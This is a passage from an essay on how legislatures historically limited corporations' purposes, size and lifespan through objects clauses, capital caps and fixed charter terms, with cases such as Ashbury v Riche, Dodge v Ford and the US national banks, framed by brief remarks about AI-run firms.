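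He had alleged that many citizens wanted water and did not get it, but he had not named any of them or claimed that they ever asked for it. Justice Sutherland wrote that the company could not supply people whose wishes it did not know about, and that a court could not hold a trial over an unspoken desire. In his view, the state had also waived its right to the forfeiture, which would have been an obstacle even to a well-drafted complaint. Since 1818 the legislature had treated the company as still in existence, and it had deposited public money in the company's bank on condition that the bank lend the state $1 million. The state had also owned 1,000 of the company's shares since 1809, collected dividends and voted for directors, so it could hardly claim not to know how the business was run.

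Sutherland thought it too obvious to discuss that banking was a "monied transaction". The Manhattan Company also benefited from having been chartered in 1799, before New York passed its law restraining unauthorised banking in 1804. According to Sutherland, that law had been decisive against the Utica Insurance Company, because the chief justice in that case thought the insurer's charter, read alone, was broad enough to allow banking. A general statute had therefore stopped an insurer from banking when its purpose clause might not have.

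The Manhattan Company's bank is the earliest ancestor of JPMorgan Chase. Until 1923, an employee pumped water at the old site every day to keep the charter valid.

### The Belgian railway

The Manhattan Company had such a loosely drafted charter that it could do nearly anything. In 1875, by contrast, Britain's highest court read a company's fairly broad purpose clause strictly, and an outsider bore the loss.

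The Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company's registered objects included making and selling railway carriages and wagons, and carrying on business as "mechanical engineers and general contractors". The company bought a concession for a railway in Belgium and hired a contractor named Riche to build it. It later repudiated the contract, and Riche sued. LawTeacher's *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Co v Riche* (2018) explains that until this case the law was unclear on what happened when a company did something lawful that its objects clause did not cover.

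The House of Lords decided that the contract was void from the start. The judges took "general contractors" to mean contractors in the same line as mechanical engineers, since otherwise the phrase would have permitted any business. Building a railway did not fit that meaning. Even a unanimous vote of the shareholders could not make the contract valid. The Companies Act 1862 allowed only two kinds of change to a company's memorandum of association, the founding document that contained the objects clause, and neither allowed a company to change its objects.

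Riche could have read the memorandum, because it was a public document, but to protect himself he would also have had to predict how the House of Lords would interpret two words in it. The directors who signed the contract were much better placed to know whether the company was allowed to build a railway, yet the rule released the company from the contract they had mistakenly signed.

Lawyers responded by listing every business a client might want to enter. In *Cotman v Brougham* (1918), a company that had set out to run rubber estates had underwritten shares in an oil company. Its memorandum had thirty separate heads of objects, according to Casemine, a legal database. The House of Lords had doubts about such broad drafting but accepted the memorandum as valid because the registrar had issued a certificate of incorporation, which the statute made conclusive. From then on, a British company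 still needed an objects clause, but a competent lawyer could draft one that ruled out very little.

### How the limit became optional

Once most companies had such clauses, the doctrine mainly affected the badly advised. Parliament weakened it in stages. A 1972 statute protected outsiders who dealt with a company's directors in good faith, and another in 1989 let a company simply declare that it was a general commercial company. Under the Companies Act 2006, a company's objects are unrestricted unless its own articles restrict them. Even then, a restriction does not invalidate a contract with an outsider, so someone in Riche's position would normally win today. Shareholders can still complain that the directors have exceeded their authority.

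American business interests pushed in the same direction. Courts had to parse charters closely in many ultra vires cases, and they did so inconsistently. Railroads kept asking legislatures for amendments as routes changed and companies merged. The Pennsylvania Railroad's charter confined it to rail transport within the state. Pollman writes that after years of building political influence, the railroad persuaded the legislature to charter a second company for general business purposes and used that company to buy lines elsewhere.

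Delaware law now allows a corporation "to conduct or promote any lawful business or purposes". A Delaware company that still has a narrow purpose clause generally cannot use it to escape a contract. But a shareholder can ask a court to block an unauthorised act, the company can sue the directors responsible, and the state's attorney general can seek an injunction or dissolution. Corporations are also still limited to lawful business, and Pollman points out that directors who knowingly break the law breach their duty of good faith, even if they expect the shareholders to profit.

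### Whom the clause protected

Purpose clauses may have faded because investors no longer wanted them. Pollman draws on work by Hansmann and Mariana Pargendler, who found that the shareholders of many early companies were also their customers. A farmer who bought shares in a canal so he could ship his grain would not have wanted the directors to put his money into a bank, and the purpose clause gave him a limit he could enforce in court. By the late nineteenth century, most shareholders wanted a profit and cared much less where it came from, so a narrow clause got in their way. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2021), in *Should Corporations have a Purpose?*, likewise treat purpose as a voluntary tool for the people involved in a company rather than a way for the state to pursue public policy.

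Guenther (2019), in *Of Bodies Politic and Pecuniary*, gives more weight to the public, finding that early American corporations often had openly public purposes. But he also notes that many early shareholders did not expect a financial return on their shares, which fits the story of the farmer and the canal. The investors in a local canal or turnpike were largely the same people as the public it served, and the purpose clause protected both.

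This does not work for manufacturers, whose shareholders were seldom their main customers. Joseph Angell and Samuel Ames wrote in an 1832 treatise, quoted in *Changing Corporate Purpose* (2026), that public benefit is sufficient consideration for a grant of corporate privileges. A legislature that accepted more cloth as a public benefit could charter almost any mill, and the purpose clause then protected the public only by requiring the mill to keep making cloth.

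The investor theory does not easily explain the Ashbury rule. If the objects clause existed only for the shareholders' benefit, a unanimous vote should have been enough to waive it. The rule makes more sense as protection for creditors and future shareholders, who had no vote. Banking doesn't fit the theory either, since New York acted against the Utica Insurance Company to defend the state's control over who could run a bank.

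On balance, the investor account seems stronger. Shareholders had money at stake and could sue, whereas New York waited decades to challenge the Manhattan Company and then did it badly. Legislators also excluded banks and railroads from many of the laws that allowed incorporation for "any lawful business". Where they cared most about what a company did, they relied on separate statutes rather than on purpose clauses written by the founders.

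### What a purpose limit needs in order to bind

A legislature that wants a purpose clause to bind a company has to decide what the company may do with spare money. A successful company will have profits to invest, and if it may invest them in any lawful business, the rest of the clause no longer limits it. If the Manhattan Company's charter had allowed it to invest surplus capital only in public stock, Burr would have needed another way to set up his bank.

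A purpose clause also needs an enforcer who does not gain from the breach. New York owned shares in the company it was supposed to police, deposited money with it and borrowed from it. Shareholders will sue if a new line of business threatens their money, but they have little reason to object to one that makes them richer. That is a serious weakness if the firm's owners want growth above all, whether or not AI systems run the firm.

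Kaja reaches a similar conclusion with a decision tree in which a company keeps to its purpose only if the law makes abandoning it more expensive. This result follows almost directly from his assumption that keeping to the purpose otherwise costs more. The assumption is reasonable for a company with a profitable opportunity outside its charter, and in that case the size of the penalty and who bears it matter a great deal. Voiding the contract punished Riche, whereas an injunction before the deal closes, or a claim against the directors afterwards, puts more of the cost on the people who chose to exceed the limit.

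Finally, the owners must not be able to rewrite the clause by themselves. Modern British and Delaware companies can usually amend their purposes by a shareholder vote, so their owners can widen a narrow clause if they choose. Requiring the legislature's consent is stricter, but the Pennsylvania Railroad got that consent once it had become powerful enough.

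## Limiting how large a corporation may grow: caps on capital, land and debt

To enforce a purpose clause, a court has to decide what phrases such as "general contractors" mean. A cap is a number, which ought to be easier to enforce. But lawmakers had to choose what to cap, and a company that is small by one measure can be huge by another.

| What the law limited | Example | What it left free |
|---|---|---|
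| Authorised stock, at par value | $100,000 under New York's 1811 law for manufacturers | Debts and retained profits |
| Total property | A Michigan trial court's 1917 order against the Ford Motor Company | Profits that the company paid out |
| Land | 500 acres for most Maryland mining companies until 1918 | Everything except land |
| Debt | Debts no greater than the company's capital, or a multiple of it | Stock and retained profits |

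Par value is the face amount that a charter assigns to each share. A company with a $100,000 cap and $100 par shares can issue 1,000 of them. If the business does well and the shares sell for $300, their par value is still $100, and the company is still at its cap.

Ford's accounts for July 1916, given in the Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), show that a company can be well under one kind of cap and far over another. Ford had $2 million of capital stock, or 8 percent of the $25 million that Michigan allowed. Its total assets were $132 million, more than five times that limit. It owed about $13.8 million, not counting reserves for depreciation and fire insurance. This was almost seven times its capital stock, so Ford would have broken a rule that debts could not exceed stock. Land made up only 4 percent of its assets, so an acreage limit would not have applied to nearly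 all of what it owned.

### The ceilings and Brandeis's catalogue

The best-known list of American caps on corporate size is in Justice Louis Brandeis's partial dissent in *Liggett v. Lee*, a 1933 U.S. Supreme Court case. Florida charged chain stores higher licence fees than independent shops, and the majority struck down an extra charge on chains with stores in more than one county. Brandeis, a longstanding critic of big business, argued that a state which could refuse to let corporations trade at all could also charge the large ones more. He cited the old caps to show that legislatures had long treated corporate size as their concern.

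His figures for three leading industrial states are:

| State | First ceiling under a general law | Later ceilings | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | $100,000 (1811) | $2 million (1875), $5 million (1881) | 1890 |
| Massachusetts | $200,000 (1851) | $500,000 (1855), $1 million (1871) | 1899 for manufacturers, 1903 for other businesses |
| Pennsylvania | $500,000 (1863) | $1 million (1874), or $5 million for iron and steel | 1905 |

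Ceilings also differed by trade. New York allowed $60,000 for leather makers in 1817 and $50,000 for salt makers in 1821. In 1870 Massachusetts set a limit of $5,000 for companies that bred herring. Brandeis inferred that lawmakers were estimating how much capital an efficient business of each kind needed.

Companies that obtained a special charter from the legislature could have much more capital. Sylla and Wright's list for 1812 includes three New York manufacturers chartered in 1811 and 1812, just as the general law was coming into use. The Westchester County Manufacturing Society and the Clason Woollen Manufacturing Society each had $500,000 of authorised capital, and the New York Manufacturing Company had $1.2 million. The company ranked 200th had $200,000, so no company formed under the general law could have been large enough for the top 200.

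Special charters usually stated either an exact capital or a range, but Hilt found a maximum in only 11 of the 27 general laws for manufacturers in force in 1860. Two thirds of the New England and Southern laws had one, but none of the laws in New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Maryland did. Brandeis's statement that limits on authorised capital were "long universal" is therefore roughly right for special charters but wrong for general laws, at least those for manufacturers. He moves from New York's early ceilings for manufacturers to the general business law of 1875 without mentioning that the state's law for manufacturers had no maximum in 1860, though he notes in a footnote that Pennsylvania's law of 1849 had none until 1863.

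Some states had dropped the ceilings or done without them before the Civil War and imposed them afterwards, so the limits did not start out strict everywhere and then steadily loosen. Brandeis's repeal dates, for which he cites individual statutes, are more useful than his generalisation, and they show that some ceilings survived well into the twentieth century. Michigan removed its limit in 1921 and Missouri in 1927, and Texas still had one for certain corporations when he wrote.

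### What a company could do at its ceiling

The most direct response to a cap was to ask for a higher one. In an 1870s case about a horse-drawn railway, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a board could not increase the stock beyond the charter's limit without express authority, because the change was too fundamental. Under a general law, shareholders could often vote for an increase, but only up to the statutory maximum. To go beyond that, they needed the legislature to pass a special act or raise the maximum for everyone.

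New York's limit for ocean shipping companies shows how accommodating a legislature could be. According to Brandeis, lawmakers set it at $2 million in 1852 and doubled it a year later. They raised it to $8 million in 1866 and to $20 million in 1867, then cut it back to $4 million in 1875. The increases in consecutive years suggest that lawmakers were responding to particular companies more than following a settled view of how large a shipping line should be.

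A company could also grow by borrowing, because a loan adds to its assets without adding to its stock. Many legislatures therefore limited debt separately. Hilt finds such a limit in 13 of the 27 laws, and it usually kept a company's debts below its capital or some multiple of it. Almost half the states still limited corporate debt in 1903.

Retaining profits was even simpler. If a company earns $20,000 and keeps it, accountants record the money as surplus, the amount by which assets exceed debts and stock. The company has issued no new shares and taken on no new debt, so neither a stock cap nor a debt cap applies.

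Finally, the owners could form a sister company with its own ceiling. For most of the nineteenth century, however, a corporation generally had no power to own stock in another, so the same people had to hold shares in both companies directly. Their interests could diverge once some of them sold shares in only one. Michigan removed this difficulty for manufacturers in 1917 by letting them own subsidiaries. The same act doubled the stock ceiling to $50 million.

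### From $100,000 to $400,000

Suppose a cotton mill may issue no more than $100,000 of stock, and its debts may not exceed its stock. It can reach $400,000 in assets as follows:

| Step | Stock | Debt | Surplus | Total assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mill sells 1,000 shares at $100 each | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| It borrows as much as the law allows | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
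| It keeps $200,000 of profit | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |

The mill is within both limits at every step. If S is the stock cap, m is the permitted ratio of debt to stock, and R is the profit the mill has kept, then

maximum assets = S × (1 + m) + R

Here that is $100,000 × 2 + $200,000. The law fixes S and m, which together limit how much money the mill can raise from outsiders. Only the mill's profits and the amount its owners take out limit R.

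How long this takes depends mainly on dividends. Suppose the mill earns 12 percent a year on its assets before paying 6 percent interest on its loan. Its profit in the first year is $24,000 − $6,000 = $18,000. Assets pass $400,000 in the eighth year if the owners keep all the profit in the business, and in the fifteenth if they take half of it as dividends.

How much the mill can borrow also depends on whether "capital" in the debt limit includes surplus. If it does, the mill now has $300,000 of capital and can borrow another $200,000, which brings its assets to $600,000. A $100,000 cap on total property, by contrast, would have stopped the mill from using its first loan to expand.

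Ford did much the same thing on a larger scale. Its founders paid in $100,000 in 1903, $49,000 of it in cash and the rest in patents, machinery and contracts. In 1908 the shareholders raised the stock to $2 million and paid for the increase with $1.9 million of dividends that the company owed them. By July 1916 the surplus was $112 million, even though the company had paid $41 million in special dividends since 1911.

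### The asset cap that Ford escaped

Ford Motor Company's growth led to a lawsuit over whether Michigan's $25 million cap on a corporation's stock also limited its size. Henry Ford owned 58 percent of the company, and John and Horace Dodge together owned 10 percent. In 1916 Ford announced that the company would pay no more special dividends and would put its profits into expansion, including a smelting plant on the River Rouge. The Dodges sued for a dividend. They also argued that the cap applied to all the capital a company used, whether it came from shareholders or from profits, and that Ford Motor was already well over it.

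The trial judge agreed. He reasoned that the legislature must have thought large corporate capital would do harm, and that the limit would be pointless if a company could exceed it by keeping its profits. He also reasoned that allowing this would be unfair, since an old company could grow to any size while a new one could not start with more than $25 million.

His decree of December 1917 shows what a working cap on total size might look like. It froze the company's fixed assets, such as land, buildings and machinery, at their current level, but let the company finish what was already under way. The company could keep only as much cash and other liquid assets as it reasonably needed to run those plants, and had to pay out any excess as dividends. The decree's stated purpose was to set a maximum for the company's total assets.

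The Michigan Supreme Court reversed this part of the decree in 1919, though it upheld an order that the company pay shareholders a dividend of about $19.3 million, a tenth of it to the Dodges. The court read the statute as limiting only the capital that founders assembled at the start. It acknowledged that Michigan's 1853 law might have limited more than that, because it said that an increase in stock, together with "the existing capital", could not exceed $500,000. But the legislature had dropped those words from later acts, and the court would not read them back into the statute.

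As a reading of the statute, this seems right. The trial judge's argument about purpose is still a good one, and a legislature that accepted it would have had to say "total assets" where Michigan said "capital stock". It would also have needed someone to enforce the rule. The decree would have left a court to decide, year after year, how much cash a carmaker reasonably required, and the people asking for it were minority shareholders who wanted dividends. If all the owners had wanted to reinvest, as Ford did, nobody inside the company would have had a reason to sue. (The same would be true of an AI-run firm whose owners agreed on growth.)

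### Whether the ceilings held companies back

The best early evidence comes from New York. If $100,000 had been too little for most manufacturers, their founders should have kept applying for special charters, which could allow more. They mostly stopped, according to the counts by Lamoreaux, in *Manufacturing companies chartered in New York*:

| Years | Special acts | Companies formed under the general law | Share by special act |
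|---|---|---|---|
| 1811 | 13 | 11 | 54% |
| 1812–1814 | 13 | 80 | 14% |
| 1815–1820 | 3 | 29 | 9% |

These figures suggest, though not conclusively, that most manufacturers could accept the ceiling. Some founders may have wanted more than $100,000 and settled for less to avoid petitioning. Others may have needed a special act because their industry was not on the general law's list. The last row also covers a bad period for manufacturing, when filings under the general law fell to one a year in 1819 and 1820, so few people were planning large factories. It would help to know how many companies registered with exactly $100,000, because a cluster there would suggest that the ceiling limited them.

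Hilt notes that in most cases a ceiling on capital meant that a firm that wanted to become very large had to ask the legislature for a special charter. This option narrowed as states banned special charters, starting with New York's constitution of 1846, which allowed them only where a general law could not serve the purpose. Lawmakers then came under pressure to raise the ceilings in their general laws, and many did. Maine's went from $50,000 in 1862 to $10 million in 1891. Increases on that scale suggest that ceilings did constrain some companies, but usually only until the legislature next changed the law.

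Brandeis thought the leading industrial states finally gave up their limits because companies could avoid them by incorporating elsewhere, not because the states stopped believing in them. Companies had other reasons to leave, including gaining the freedom to own stock in other companies, so their departure doesn't show that the ceilings were a serious obstacle. Hilt leaves open whether restrictive general laws led to fewer or smaller corporations.

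### Monopoly, creditors and industrial policy

Brandeis attributed these limits to fear of monopoly, of the power of capital over labour, and of something like mortmain, in which land passed to churches and other bodies that never died and so never had to give it up. Limits on land fit that last fear well. Maryland restricted mining companies to 500 acres, or 1,000 in Allegany County, and to $3 million of capital. Vermont made the link to monopoly explicit in 1911, when it barred a company from having more than $10 million of capital if a judge of the state's supreme court thought that so large a sum would tend to create a monopoly or restrain competition.

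The other common explanation is that lawmakers wanted to protect creditors. This fits debt limits, which Hilt classes as creditor protection, since a lender is safer if the company cannot keep taking on more loans. But it fits a maximum on stock poorly. Shareholders' money absorbs losses before creditors lose anything, so creditors would want more of it. A company at its stock ceiling that needs outside money has to borrow, which makes its existing lenders less safe. A legislature that was thinking of creditors would set a minimum capital instead, and 10 of Hilt's 27 laws did. New York's 1848 revision added a debt limit and other creditor protections to a law that had no stock ceiling in 1860.

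Hilt treats stock ceilings as a form of state control, along with fixed terms, lists of permitted industries and similar rules. He finds that states that had already chartered many corporations relative to their population put fewer of these controls into their general laws. This fits Brandeis's account if legislators feared corporations less as they got used to them. But the comparison covers only 24 states and doesn't separate the ceilings from the other controls, so it is weak evidence about ceilings in particular.

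The CLS Blue Sky Blog post argues that early general laws were industrial policy. If so, a legislature would have set each cap at about the size of business it hoped to encourage, and decided on larger ventures itself. That would explain a $5,000 limit on herring breeders better than fear of monopoly does. For New York in 1811, it also seems more likely than a general fear of size, because the legislators who limited ordinary manufacturers to $100,000 were also chartering others with five to twelve times as much.

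## Limiting how long a corporation may last: fixed terms and renewal

A fixed term sets a date by which a company needs new permission to continue. If the legislature refuses, the company has to collect what it is owed, pay its debts, return the remainder to its shareholders and close. The term doesn't restrict the company's growth from year to year, which is what a capital cap is meant to do.

A legislature had the most leverage over a company when the company's charter was about to expire, because the company needed a renewal to continue. Before then, the legislature usually needed the company's agreement to impose new conditions, unless it had kept the power to change or repeal the charter early. When New York set up its Safety Fund in 1829, for example, most of the state's banks had charters close to expiry, so they had to contribute or close.

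According to *Finite Ventures* (Schwartz 2026), early state corporation laws required founders to write a fixed term into the charter, often of no more than 20 years, the limit New York set in 1811. In the late nineteenth century, states began to permit perpetual existence, which is now the default. A Delaware corporation, for example, has perpetual existence unless its certificate of incorporation sets an end date.

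Few companies would last long enough to reach the end of a 20-year term. Schwartz cites government figures showing that about half of new American businesses close within five years and only a quarter last 15 years. But the survivors include the large, successful companies that a legislature is most likely to worry about.

### The Bank of England bought its renewals

Parliament created the Bank of England in 1694 to raise money for a war with France. Investors lent the government £1.2 million at 8 percent and in return became a corporation that could carry on banking. From August 1705, Parliament could dissolve the Bank by repaying the loan and giving a year's notice. Broz and Grossman (2004), in *Paying for privilege*, call this the option date. The Bank continued if Parliament did nothing, so this was not an expiry date.

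Parliament renewed the charter nine times by 1844:

| Renewal | Years left to the old option date | New option date | Main financial terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1697 | 8 | 1710 | Investors subscribed £1 million of new capital, mostly in government debt that was trading at a 40% discount |
| 1708 | 1 | 1732 | The Bank lent £400,000 without interest |
| 1713 | 19 | 1742 | The Bank circulated £1.2 million of government bills for a fee |
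| 1742 | 0 | 1764 | The Bank lent £1.6 million without interest |
| 1764 | 0 | 1786 | The Bank paid £110,000 and lent £1 million at 3% for two years |
| 1781 | 5 | 1812 | The Bank lent £2 million at 3% for three years |
| 1800 | 12 | 1833 | The Bank lent £3 million without interest for six years |
| 1833 | 0 | 1855 | The government repaid a quarter of its debt to the Bank |
| 1844 | 11 | 1855 | No new loan |

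Five of the nine renewals came at least five years early. Broz and Grossman find that government deficits, largely from wars, tended to grow before a renewal, and grew more before the very early ones. A new charter was also more likely after the Bank's share price had risen, which they interpret as Parliament trying to recover some of the Bank's unexpected profits. Nine renewals are a small sample for a statistical model, but the 1781 and 1800 renewals both came during expensive wars, which is consistent with their explanation.

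When the government renewed a charter early, it gave up much of the advantage of having a deadline. In 1781 the prime minister, Lord North, wanted to borrow £2 million from the Bank of England to pay down navy debt. George Savile, who represented Yorkshire, objected that the government was selling a monopoly worth several million pounds for £150,000 and would get better terms if it waited for peace. The £150,000 was what the government would save over three years by borrowing £2 million at 3 percent instead of 5.5 percent (£2,000,000 × 0.025 × 3). The renewal extended the Bank's privileges by 26 years, so on Savile's figure the state received less than £6,000 for each extra year. North put the public's gain at £300,000 to £500,000, still under £20,000 a year. The House of Commons approved the deal by 109 votes to 30.

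Parliament also found it hard to threaten the Bank with closure. The government would have had to repay everything it owed the Bank, and it would have lost a lender it relied on in wartime. Investors in any replacement would have wondered whether Parliament might close that bank too. Several renewals therefore gave the Bank more protection. In 1697, two years after a rival had tried to start up, Parliament promised to charter no other bank, and in 1708 it barred associations of more than six people from banking in England. O'Brien and Palma (2023), in *Not an ordinary bank but a great engine of state*, describe the large amounts of credit the Bank went on to supply to the British state and the private economy.

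In 1833 Parliament confirmed that other joint-stock companies could take deposits in London. Broz and Grossman suggest that the government had become more willing to weaken the monopoly because it had found other ways to borrow. That seems right, and it suggests that a deadline gives real leverage only to a government that could manage without the company.

### The East India Company lost its monopolies one at a time

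The East India Company was also tied to the state by debt. Historians usually say that Oliver Cromwell's 1657 charter made its capital permanent, but *The Legal and Political Foundations of Permanent Capital*, a conference paper, argues from the company's minutes that it locked in its capital by contract in 1665. In 1698 the company lent all of that capital to the Crown, which could repay the loan in theory but not in practice. The paper finds a similar pattern at the Bank of England. In both cases, a government that wanted to close the company would first have had to find the money to repay it.

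Parliament could still change what the company was allowed to do. From 1793 it renewed the company's privileges for 20 years at a time. Merchants in ports such as Liverpool and Glasgow knew when the next renewal was due and campaigned for a share of the trade. In 1813 Parliament opened trade with India to other British merchants but let the company keep its monopoly on trade with China. In 1833 it ended the China monopoly too and told the company to wind up its commercial business. The company kept governing much of India for another 20-year term, and its shareholders received a fixed dividend of 10.5 percent a year from Indian revenues.

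In *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England*, Bogart describes the monopoly as part of a limited-access order, in which the governing coalition restricts who may enter a market. In the more fragile of these systems, the coalition's commitments to favoured groups are unstable. Regular renewal dates gave Parliament an orderly way to change such a commitment. Parliament removed one privilege at a time and compensated the shareholders, so it never had to choose between keeping the whole company and abolishing it. But Indian taxpayers, who had no vote in Parliament, paid for ending the last monopoly.

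### Congress let two national banks expire

Alexander Hamilton, the first U.S. treasury secretary, based his plan for a national bank on the Bank of England's charter. Congress chartered the Bank of the United States in 1791 with $10 million of capital and a 20-year term, after which the charter would lapse unless Congress renewed it.

The shareholders asked for a renewal in 1808, but as Hill recounts in *The First Bank of the United States*, Congress did not seriously debate it until January 1811, less than two months before the charter ran out. The House voted 65 to 64 to postpone the bill indefinitely. The Senate split 17 to 17, and Vice President George Clinton broke the tie against the bank. Opponents argued that Congress had no constitutional power to charter a bank, and they disliked the foreigners who held most of its shares. If Hamilton had also copied the rule that the bank continued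 unless the legislature acted, its opponents would have needed a law to end it, and President Madison, who by then accepted the bank, might well have refused to sign one.

Accounts differ on whether state-chartered banks wanted the national bank's charter renewed. Hill writes that they feared its competition and power. But the National Monetary Commission's *The First and Second Banks of the United States* describes petitions for renewal from the Bank of New York and from four banks in Philadelphia, which expected a sudden liquidation to hurt them. It also reports that agents of state banks were already in Washington, hoping to receive the government's deposits. The state banks probably disagreed among themselves, depending on whether they expected to gain more from the deposits than they would lose from the liquidation.

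The bank's opponents accused it of using the deadline unfairly. Citizens of Pittsburgh claimed it was pressuring borrowers and state banks to win their support. The *Aurora*, a hostile newspaper, said the bank was cutting lending to cause distress and force Congress to renew. Mathew Carey, a publisher and former bank director who supported renewal, blamed the shortage of money on new branch banks and the exchange rate with London. The evidence from 1811 is inconclusive, but the next national bank did use its lending this way.

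In 1816 Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States, again for 20 years. The bank had $35 million of capital, could hold up to $55 million of property, and paid the government $1.5 million for the charter. In January 1832, four years before the charter ran out and with a presidential election due that autumn, the bank asked for a renewal. Both houses passed a renewal bill, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed it in July and then won re-election.

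Hill, in *The Second Bank of the United States*, describes what followed. By late 1833 Jackson had moved most of the government's deposits to state banks. Nicholas Biddle, the bank's president, restricted credit and called in loans, hoping that the public would blame Jackson and that he would give way. Instead, Biddle strengthened Jackson's claim that the bank served the wealthy, and in April 1834 the House voted against a new charter. (Hill adds that Biddle was not above lending to his friends while refusing people who were less friendly.)

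The two refusals show that a government can hold even the country's largest company to its term. But they also show that, before the term ends, such a company can lobby for years, lend to people whose support it needs, and make the public suffer because its own future is uncertain. The risk to the public depends on the company, since a bakery with an expiring charter could not have done much harm by closing early.

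### What became of the first bank's business

After losing the 1811 vote, the first bank asked for two more years to wind up. Committees in both houses refused. The Senate committee reasoned that if Congress had no power to grant the charter, it had no power to extend it. Trustees took over the bank's affairs and cut its outstanding loans from $14.6 million to $7.2 million in six months.

Shareholders had received 95 percent of the bank's original capital by April 1813, and later payments brought the total to 109 percent by 1834. The economist Condy Raguet calculated that these payments were worth 97 percent of that capital on the day the charter expired, after allowing for the delays. The shares had once sold at 156 percent of their face value. The owners therefore recovered roughly what the founders had paid in but lost the extra value of a continuing business with government deposits.

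Meanwhile the trustees looked for another charter. They offered Pennsylvania $500,000, plus a loan of the same amount, for a 20-year state charter with $5 million of capital. The payment was a tenth of the proposed capital, whereas the payment Congress got from the second bank in 1816 was less than a twentieth of that bank's capital. The National Monetary Commission thinks the offer failed because it was so generous. Pennsylvanians concluded that banking must be enormously profitable and that many small banks should share the profits.

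New York was more willing to grant a charter. The Bank of America, whose lobbyists caused the bribery scandal of 1812, was partly a successor to the national bank. The old bank's stock was to make up $5 million of the new bank's planned $6 million capital. New York charged $400,000 for the charter but waived the fee when the bank later reduced its capital.

In Philadelphia, the merchant Stephen Girard, who had been the old bank's largest shareholder, opened a private bank without a charter in May 1812, using $1.2 million of his own capital. He had bought the old bank's building and the cashier's house for $120,000, less than a third of what they had cost. He kept the old bank's staff at the same salaries, and most of its customers opened accounts with him. To give his bank some of the permanence of a corporation, he put its property in trust so that depositors would be paid promptly if he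 died.

The fixed term had still broken up a very large company. Girard's bank was much smaller than the old one, and about 120 other banks opened between 1811 and 1815. It is less clear whether the public gained. Albert Gallatin, treasury secretary at the time, later argued that the old bank would have restrained the new ones and kept them from suspending payments in coin in 1814. His argument is plausible, though he had campaigned for renewal and the War of 1812 would have strained the banks in any case.

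Pennsylvania gave the second national bank a state charter in 1836, and the bank operated under it until it failed in 1841. A company that loses its charter from one government can often get one from another.

### Investment near the end of a term

A fixed term can discourage useful investment long before it expires. Suppose a bridge company with a 20-year charter could add a second span for $50,000, which would bring in $5,000 a year after expenses. Its owners want a return of at least 6 percent, and they expect the span to be worth nothing to them after the charter expires. With n years left, the span is worth

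$5,000 × (1 − 1.06⁻ⁿ) ÷ 0.06

That is about $57,000 with 20 years left, so the company should build. With 10 years left it is about $37,000, and the company would lose money by building. The break-even point is just under 16 years, so the company would stop making such investments after about the fourth year of its charter.

The owners may expect a renewal. If renewal were free and permanent, a 28 percent chance of it would be enough to justify building with 10 years left. The effect of a term on investment therefore depends heavily on how likely the owners think renewal is. A legislature that always renews will discourage little investment, but it will also gain little leverage.

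The effect of a fixed term also depends on what the company owns. A bank's short-term loans turn back into cash within months, which is why the first national bank's shareholders did fairly well. A bridge can't be turned into cash that quickly, and neither can a semiconductor factory, which Schwartz says might take five years and $10 billion to build. A legislature could reduce the problem by promising to buy such assets at a fair price when the charter ends, though it would need the money to do so.

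Modern American law connects a company's lifespan to its directors' duties. In *The Perpetual Corporation*, Schwartz (2012) argued that directors must take a long-term view because their corporation has perpetual existence, and a Delaware court adopted this reasoning in 2013. Schwartz writes that directors of a company with a fixed end date should instead aim to produce as much value as possible by that date.

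In 1973, the Australian writer Shann Turnbull proposed a different kind of term, in which the shareholders' rights would pass gradually to a public trustee, who would hold a majority of them after 25 years and all of them after 50. He was worried about foreign companies such as General Motors, whose Australian subsidiary had sent it profits for decades. The business would survive the end of its term, but its owners would have even less reason to invest in the later years than the bridge company does.

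### Why investment funds still choose a fixed term

Most private equity and venture capital funds, which buy stakes in companies and later sell them, last ten years. Investors hand control of their money to a management firm, which typically charges 2 percent a year and takes 20 percent of the profits. They worry that the managers will waste the money or simply collect fees. Schwartz argues that a fixed term limits agency costs, the losses owners suffer when managers serve themselves. The managers must return the money on a known date, and they will struggle to raise another fund if the results are poor.

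The industry's standard contract lets a fund extend its term by at most two years. The first extension needs the approval of a committee of investors, and the second needs the consent of a majority of all investors. Investors sometimes drop the limit for managers they trust. In 2021 Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm with a long record of success, moved to a fund with no end date.

A deadline can cause bad behaviour. A special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC, raises money from the public and usually has about two years to merge with a private business. Its organisers typically get 20 percent of the shares for almost nothing, but those shares become worthless if there is no merger. As the deadline approaches, the organisers may prefer a bad merger to none, even though the other shareholders would do better to take their money back.

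Managers have also found ways to extend the term. When a private equity fund is about to expire, its managers can set up a "continuation fund" to buy some of its companies. The original investors can take cash or move their stake into the new fund. Shareholders of the old national bank similarly exchanged their stock for shares in the Bank of America. But a continuation fund has a term too, usually six years or less.

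These terms protect investors from managers, and the investors can waive them. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, shareholders can vote to remove the end date from the charter, or the company can merge into one with no end date. According to Schwartz, Uruguay still limits companies to 30 years, but shareholders can vote to revive an expired company as long as they pay out any dissenters who ask. A term the state imposes for the public's benefit has to bind the owners as well, so the legislature alone must have the power to extend it.

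A state that limits how long companies may last must also decide what owners may do with the money when a company closes. Investors in an expired fund usually get their capital back and can put it into the next one, and the management firm that runs both funds has no end date. Growth-maximizing owners whose AI systems already serve them faithfully have little reason to choose a fixed term. If the state imposed one, they could move the assets into another company with a new 20-year term, unless the law also restricted who could buy the assets or form the successor.

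## Changing and revoking charters after they are granted

A fixed term lets a legislature reconsider a company when its charter runs out, but the company may start doing harm years earlier. To act sooner, a state could change or repeal the charter by statute, or its attorney general could ask a court to enforce the limits already in it. In 1819 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a state could not change a private corporation's charter without the corporation's consent, unless the state had reserved the power to do so.

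### The Dartmouth College case

The case, *Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, involved a college rather than a business. The Crown had chartered Dartmouth in 1769 under 12 trustees, who filled their own vacancies. In 1816 New Hampshire's legislature renamed it Dartmouth University, raised the number of trustees to 21 and added a board of overseers that could veto the trustees' decisions. The old trustees sued to recover the college's records and seal, and lost in the state's highest court.

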